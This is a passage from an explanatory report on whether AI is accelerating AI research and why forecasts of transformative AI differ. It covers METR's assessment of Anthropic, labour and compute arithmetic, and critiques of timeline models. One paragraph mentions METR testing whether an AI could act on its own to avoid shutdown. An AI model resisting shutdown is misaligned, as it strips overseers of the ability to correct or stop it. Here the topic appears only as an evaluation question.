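Suppose, using made-up numbers, that progress is running at twice its old pace and will reach four times that old pace in six months. If the next doubling, to eight times, required the same amount of improvement in AI, it would take three months, because the improvement would come twice as fast. The table shows what happens if each doubling requires more improvement than the one before.

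| Improvement each doubling requires, relative to the last | Months for each of the next four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 11 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 16 months |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 months |
| Three times as much | 6, 9, 13.5, 20.3 | 49 months |

If the requirement never grew, any number of doublings would fit into 12 months, and only something outside the calculation, such as a chip shortage, would stop the process. If the requirement tripled with each doubling, AI would still speed up research, but each doubling would take longer than the last. The acceleration has lasted only about a year, which is too short to tell these cases apart.

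### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees but did not try the unreleased models.

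METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

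The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Other ways of analysing the same data, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of tasks varies, give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit about equally well.

METR also based its overall judgement on the interviews and on internal data it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

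Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Its reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can argue about the 1.9.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but were now trying far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

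Anthropic's public statements had been slightly more cautious than its private figures. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

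### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra estimated how much more. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of two growth rates:

g = g_c + g_s

Here g_c is the growth in computation and g_s is the growth from software. If g doubles while computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra growth. That means g_s must triple if the two had contributed equally before, or rise 2.5-fold if software had contributed two-thirds. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5 to 3 times.

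Researchers need computation to test their ideas as well. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and the computation available for experiments, C, matter equally:

software progress ∝ L^½ × C^½

If C stays on its old trend, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra widened her range for the software speed-up to 2 to 3 times because she was unsure how large it was and how much of it was due to AI. That range implies a labour boost of 4 to 9 times.

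This would be enough at first. But faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, and the human workforce is growing no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the boost may need to be about tenfold after several months. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes, which would help more than a tenfold increase in staff.

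The squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies the same arithmetic to other values. It attributes the whole acceleration to AI and does not adjust for ideas being used up.

| Overall pace, relative to before | Software pace required | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
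| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

At the low end of METR's range, AI would only have to make researchers a little more than twice as fast.

Cotra points out that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report, that the best internal model boosts their own work 12-fold. I would not put much weight on this, because the 12-fold figure comes from Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

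Other measures also suggest that AI has raised productivity, but their estimates differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

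Ryan Greenblatt was more sceptical in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier self-report. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would value having AI as much as having technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour without it.

Controlled experiments haven't settled the matter. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new data were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI.

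### From a doubling to 2027

Cotra warns in her post that, if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She reasons that better AI will speed up researchers more, and they will then produce the next improvement sooner. This can happen within a year only if the problems don't get much harder along the way. Davidson's toy model also gives about a year, if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

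The AI Futures Project started from the part of the speed-up that METR credits to AI. Lifland and colleagues put this at 1.7 times, which is what 80% of a doubling comes to on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

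- Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, along a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Assuming that the boost staff report will keep growing exponentially gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

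The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so the 2027 forecast doesn't require an explosive feedback loop. It requires only that the recent pace continues and that the group is right about how good an AI researcher has to be. But the methods rely heavily on data from one company, so they are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

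### Could experiments become the bottleneck?

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, because that depends on whether AI's improvements to AI research could sustain the acceleration without extra computation.

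On the strictest version of the bottleneck view, faster researchers achieve very little unless the computation for their experiments also grows faster. Davidson thinks a doubling of progress at Anthropic rules this out, but a milder version could still be true. If experiments take up a quarter of a research project and AI can't shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers would finish projects only four times as fast. That limit is compatible with the 2.5-fold to threefold increase in Cotra's arithmetic but leaves little room for more. If experiments took up half the project, the limit would be a factor of two, which is less than the increase she thinks has already happened.

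Cotra's formula has no such ceiling. Every tenfold increase in labour multiplies software progress by about 3.2, however little computation there is for each idea. This may be a reasonable approximation for a tenfold increase but a bad one for a thousandfold increase, and the forecasts of superintelligence rely on it most for the larger increases.

Davidson also raises the possibility that many important algorithms work only in very large training runs. However quickly researchers worked, they would then struggle to find these algorithms until such runs became affordable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge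 how strong that finding is.

Another objection is that Anthropic may have kept experiments from becoming a bottleneck so far by buying more computation for them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, but that doesn't show how much went to research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computation. Its model makes software progress proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor and C is computation, and it concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half.

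The difference affects Cotra's arithmetic. In Tadepalli's model, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if computation stays fixed, but only 2.5 times as much of each if labour and computation rise together. The loop would then depend on chips as well as better AI, and a government could slow it by restricting the computation laboratories use for research.

Still, Tadepalli and METR may be answering partly different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra computation because AI had made it more useful, the progress would not have happened without AI, even though chips contributed to it directly.

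### Is Anthropic catching up with OpenAI?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look slow by comparison.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, offers a third in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that started in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's own doubling came in late 2025. Perhaps both companies got the same one-off benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic simply got it later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports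 the first part of this account, since it finds a 90% acceleration across the industry in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models.

This explanation fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but most of the evidence for that claim is redacted. More data would help distinguish a one-off benefit, which should leave progress on a steeper straight line, from a strong loop, which should make the line keep bending upwards.

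Part of the rise may also be a one-time jump rather than a faster pace. The Mythos models, which were larger than their predecessors, scored unusually well. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump might reflect extra computation, or a company tuning its models to its own internal benchmarks. Newer unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone. Mowshowitz notes that adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

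All these estimates rely on tasks whose answers a computer can grade. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure. Deciding which experiment to try next is a different kind of work, and faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to it.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI became the second company to publish evidence of a sudden acceleration. It released the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on internal code held out of training. This loss is the prediction error L in the scaling law described earlier, measured before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven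 times as fast.

This is surprising because the scaling law implies that each tenfold increase in computation should reduce the loss by less than the one before. A steady increase in computation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

AI need not have been the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points to public reports that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described its spring 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its researchers had accumulated, and used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to know that it is true.

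A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into more capable AI. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, also notes that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds.

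The sudden change in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader indices of capability. To explain this gap, METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The loss data therefore make it less likely that only Anthropic has sped up, but they don't show that AI is the reason. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

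### Research gets cheaper inside laboratories first

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a researcher costs $1 million a year, the AI that helps them costs another $1 million, and together they do in one year what used to take a researcher ten. The work a researcher used to do in a year then costs $200,000, a fifth of the old price. Nobody outside the laboratory that built the AI can buy research labour at that price until a comparable model is on sale.

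Laboratories also have the advantage of paying for computation at cost. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary users do.

The total cost of research falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of labour, because experiments still need chips. If each year's worth of research also requires $1 million of experiments, the total in the example falls from $2 million to $1.2 million, a saving of 40%. Chips that run AI researchers also can't be used for experiments or to serve paying customers.

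Outside buyers could benefit later, when faster research makes models cheaper to run. Better algorithms alone have been cutting the cost of a given ability about threefold a year. If they improved 2.5 times as fast, the cost would fall about 16-fold a year (3^2.5), and an AI that started out 100 times as expensive as a human would match human cost after 1.7 years instead of 4.2. This assumes that the acceleration applies to running costs as much as to capabilities, and that laboratories release the cheaper models. If a laboratory kept its strongest models for its own research, transformative AI could arrive years earlier without becoming affordable to everyone else much sooner.

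## Why do forecasters who see the same evidence still disagree?

Forecasters who agree on a milestone can still differ over how far recent trends will continue and whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real jobs. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely. All three had spent hundreds of hours on the question, but Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

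*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts on questions such as how much working time AI will assist in 2030. The other 49% came from each expert's own uncertainty, and would remain even if every expert adopted the same central estimate. The figures cover the panel's first three surveys, which did not ask for the date of AGI.

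In their written explanations, the experts interpreted the same events differently. One wrote that progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called that progress "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five years could produce highly autonomous systems.

### How rare are changes this large?

Some forecasters extend recent trends, while others start from how rarely changes as large as transformative AI occur. Karnofsky described a version of the second approach in a 2021 essay on the burden of proof. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI might make it grow by 100% a year. If that were about to happen, growth should already have been speeding up when he wrote, but it was not. He thought this was a reasonable ground for doubting that transformative AI would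 arrive before about 2036.

Forecasters who agree about the evidence can still disagree widely because they started with different probabilities. Suppose one forecaster begins with a 1% chance of transformative AI within ten years and another begins with 20%. Both think the latest results are ten times as likely if transformative AI will arrive within that time than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the first should now put the chance at 9% and the second at 71%.

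One way to choose a starting point is to count failures. If people have tried something for n years without success, a simple rule puts the chance of success in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

By 2021, AI researchers had been trying for 65 years, counting from 1956, so the rule gives about a 19% chance of success by 2036. An Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky summarises used more cautious versions of this method, some of which counted researchers and computation as well as years. Its best estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's own probabilities were higher, but he thought ordinary evidence about AI could justify a difference of that size.

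The main objection to arguments from rarity is that they depend on which history the forecaster picks. Economic growth has been steady for 200 years, but over thousands of years it has accelerated, and extending that longer trend gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The counting rule also doesn't account for how close researchers have come, so its estimate for 2036 would be the same whether the best AI of 2021 was nearly good enough or useless.

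Both approaches have supporters on LEAP's panel. Experts who expect fast progress often cite METR's time horizons, while one sceptic wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years".

### From benchmark scores to whole jobs

Forecasters can also extend the same trend but disagree about how far it has to go. The timeline model published with AI 2027 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic both based their estimates on METR's 80% time horizon. According to titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), Lifland required a horizon of ten years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, while Jurkovic required only a month and a half.

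Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, Lifland should expect the superhuman coder 3.7 years later than Jurkovic does. If they double every four months, the gap is 2.1 years.

A higher threshold can't explain a date as late as Erdil's, though. His median for the automation of remote work is 2045, about 15 years after Lifland's August date for an Automated Coder. Automating remote work is a broader milestone, but at seven months per doubling, the required horizon would have to be more than 50 million times longer to account for a 15-year delay. Anyone who accepts METR's trend and still expects remote work not to be automated until 2045 probably thinks the benchmark doesn't measure something that most jobs require.

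Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, suggests why AI might do better on benchmarks than in jobs. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on these tasks. In a job, feedback may be late or contradictory, and tasks overlap. An AI can write an excellent email, but it can't follow up on yesterday's conversation with a colleague if nobody has told it what was said.

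Recent results fit both views. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Bauschard recounts. That same month, all six models in Epoch AI's test fell short of its standard for employees. Someone with Erdil's view can cite the test as evidence that jobs are much harder than benchmarks. Someone who expects AGI soon can answer that the models mostly lack context and tools, which employers can provide.

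Hastings-Woodhouse also replies that AI is best at mathematics and coding, the skills it needs to speed up AI research. If it can automate that one job, even if it can't yet do most others, it may then help researchers overcome its other weaknesses.

### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because developers have to turn new methods into useful products and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, needed decades to reorganise around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

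Many LEAP experts agree. One compared the economy to a shipping route, where a narrow canal delays everyone more as the number of ships grows. If AI makes most work much faster, whatever it can't speed up will hold back the rest, and there may be thousands of such bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet.

The AI Futures Project replied to the essay that people have adopted chatbots unusually quickly, even in cautious professions such as medicine. Slow adoption also matters less to AI research, because a laboratory can start using a new model before announcing it. Someone could accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories and still expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Their argument is stronger against early dates for milestones that require economic change, such as Cotra's tenfold increase in growth.

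Economists disagree more about AI's economic effects than about AI itself, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked economists to forecast American economic growth overall and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in 2030 was only 3.3% in that scenario, compared with 2.5% overall.

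| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last figure is small partly because economists think rapid progress would make little difference to growth. They did disagree about its probability, which a quarter of them put at 6.7% or less and another quarter at 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by 0.13 percentage points. The same move would raise expected growth far more for someone who thinks rapid progress would make growth ten times as fast.

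Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people in the AI industry with the most extreme views. They also showed respondents historical data, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. Their result is good evidence about why economists disagree with each other, but little evidence about why Kokotajlo disagrees with LEAP.

### Does AI still need new ideas?

New employees are often not very useful in their first week, but after six months they know the company's software, customers and habits. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI's inability to learn on the job this way is a major obstacle to replacing people. If today's methods can't produce that ability, forecasters can't predict its arrival by extending today's trends.

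Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI had a 60% chance of getting the basic algorithms it needs by 2043 and, if it got them, a 40% chance of learning faster than people. They pointed out that many skills take people years to learn because each attempt depends on feedback from the last. An AI can't shorten this process just by reading more, so developers would need better simulations or a way for many copies of the AI to learn in parallel.

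*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a similar dispute between Erdil and Matthew Barnett. AI can solve very hard mathematics problems but still fail at simple planning. Erdil thought missing abilities like planning could be much harder to build than specialised skills. He expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15 years.

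Hans Moravec gave a reason to take Erdil's view seriously. Skills that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, such as seeing and moving, feel easy to people but may take far more computation than abstract reasoning. Most of the difficult work may therefore remain even after AI has mastered what people find hard.

However, a missing idea may not take long to find. Reasoning models, for example, depended on new training methods and were on sale by 2024. Slow learning is also less of a handicap for software than for people, because a developer can train one model to do a job and then copy it, while every new employee has to learn the job from scratch.

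The number of missing ideas probably matters most. Suppose researchers find one every ten years on average, at random times. If AI needs only one more, they have an even chance of finding it within seven years. If it needs three, and each depends on the one before, the median wait is about 27 years. Doubling the pace of research would halve both figures. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, so two forecasters can reasonably choose different numbers.

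### Multiplying ten steps

Some forecasters list the steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did in 2023 for transformative AGI by 2043. They estimated each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% |
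| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too much delay | 70% |
| AI doesn't itself cause too much delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
| Wars don't cause too much delay | 70% |
| Pandemics don't cause too much delay | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't cause too much delay | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

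The argument has merit because people often judge a story by how plausible each part sounds and forget that all the parts have to happen. If each of ten steps has a 70% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

But this multiplication is correct only if the steps are independent or if each probability takes account of the earlier successes. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to build, in which case every step has a 95% chance of success, or hard, in which case every step has a 45% chance. Each step considered alone has a 70% chance, but success at one step makes it more likely that AI is easy to build and that the next step will succeed too. After the first success, the chance of the second is 79%, and after nine successes, the chance of the tenth is 95%. The chance that all ten succeed is therefore about 30%, roughly ten times the 3% a forecaster would get by using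 70% for every step.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they took earlier successes into account. For example, they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world. They also thought some risks would rise, because a country might start a war if a rival was about to get AGI. They kept the steps general to avoid leaving out other routes to AGI.

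The third step is the easiest to challenge. It relies on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Kokotajlo recalls objecting that their median for the computation needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Current agents also suggest that 16% was too low. On METR's tasks, a successful agent costs 3% of a $120 hourly wage, or $3.60 for each hour of human work it replaces, although those tasks cover much less than AGI would have to do.

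If running cost were certain to fall far enough, the total probability would still be only 2.5%. Also removing the five possible causes of delay would raise it to 6.6%. LEAP's AGI doesn't need to do physical work, so the robotics requirement can be removed for that milestone too, which raises the total to 11%. The contest's judges had given probabilities from about 10% to 45%. The 0.4% is therefore so low in large part because of how much the contest's definition requires and the risk of outside disruption. The remaining disagreement is about algorithms, fast learning and the supply of chips.

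### The shape of the curve

AI 2027's model shows how much a forecast can depend on an equation that few readers look at. In one version, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for all the doublings that could ever happen is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The projected time horizon, meaning the length of task an AI can manage, becomes infinite after 45 months. The computational physicist titotal pointed out that this happens whatever the starting horizon is. Under this projection, even an AI that could manage only nanosecond-long tasks in 2025 would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

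titotal then drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data at the time, if the forecaster can give a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points. The table shows when each reaches the two thresholds described earlier.

| Assumption about time horizons | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
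| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

METR's May 2026 result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, an 80% time horizon of only about three hours, has since ruled out the first two curves. The other four still give dates ranging from next year to never.

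titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug, paid titotal $500 for the help, and calculated that fixing it moved the median nine months later. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, along with some smaller ones, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

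But the group defended the accelerating curve and said it should have given the curve more weight than the original 45%. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. It also thinks long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. titotal doubts this for current AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

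If AI will eventually surpass people at everything, the infinite-horizon argument shows that the curve has to bend upwards at some point. An early date requires that bend to come before 2030, which the argument doesn't show. The original write-up conceded that the argument might have little bearing on the forecast period.

The group's broader defence is that people who refuse to use a flawed model still have to rely on their intuitions. This argument supports publishing a model but gives little reason to trust one curve over another. Until there are more data, forecasters will choose a curve largely based on their prior beliefs.

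### Who makes the forecasts?

Many of the earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. They have a reason to say that AGI is close, because saying so helps them raise money and attract customers. Some LEAP experts said they distrusted these forecasts, and one pointed to Elon Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars.

Insiders and outsiders could predict different dates even if everyone were honest. People who think AGI is coming soon are more likely to join an AI company or spend years forecasting AGI. Insiders also see unreleased models. An early date from an AI company might therefore reflect financial incentives, self-selection or better information, and readers can't tell which from the date alone.

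LEAP's data suggest that a person's profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, two groups at a time, on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would do so by chance alone. The groups were fairly small, so the test could have missed modest differences, and the industry staff on the panel may not think like their chief executives. Ted Sanders does not fit the stereotype that people at AI companies expect transformative AI soon. He was working at OpenAI when he helped estimate a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

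People without a financial interest can be biased too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys are vulnerable to the choice of respondents, the wording of questions and any numbers that respondents see first. It also notes an old tendency to predict AGI in 15 to 25 years. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 in 2026, so both groups' dates were 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, because the two surveys asked different people about different milestones. But if experts always answer "in about 24 years", we can learn little about AI from their dates.

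A forecaster's motives are a reason to give less weight to a date that comes without an argument, but they don't show that an argument is wrong.

### Can the two sides persuade each other?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people spend eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed in their forecasts of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. This is a different question from when transformative AI will arrive. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other half were specialists worried about AI, referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community.

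The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project were not what changed their minds. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that an AI had certain abilities to act on its own, such as avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents.

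That figure is an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still have a large effect. For example, a one in ten chance of narrowing the gap by 12 points also averages 1.2 points. Questions about 2030 might also help more to settle disagreements about timelines, since several of the forecasts in this report will have come true or failed by then.

Some of the causes were the same as in disputes about timelines. The two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass people. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, probably because that would suggest surprising new evidence had appeared.

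## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Most forecasts made since early 2025 underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and how much money it would earn. Predictions about shopping, public opinion and the replacement of workers were more often premature, and several well-known dates given by company leaders have already passed. This record is indirect evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, and is useful only to the extent that the date depends on the kind of progress benchmarks measure.

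In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Readers who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have predicted progress well.

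### Benchmark scores

Todd joined LEAP's panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, but he expected the best AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to the 97% he had forecast for 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

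He gives two reasons. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points, although on a steady trend a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. An error of 20 points is therefore harder to interpret than an error of a year.

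The 421 people in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed did much better. The table shows their median forecasts for the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
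| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because some respondents answered after OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score was already above the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents knew about o3 and gave much higher numbers.

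Among benchmarks, optimists were most clearly wrong about SWE-bench Verified. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the actual top score was only 74.5%.

### Time horizons

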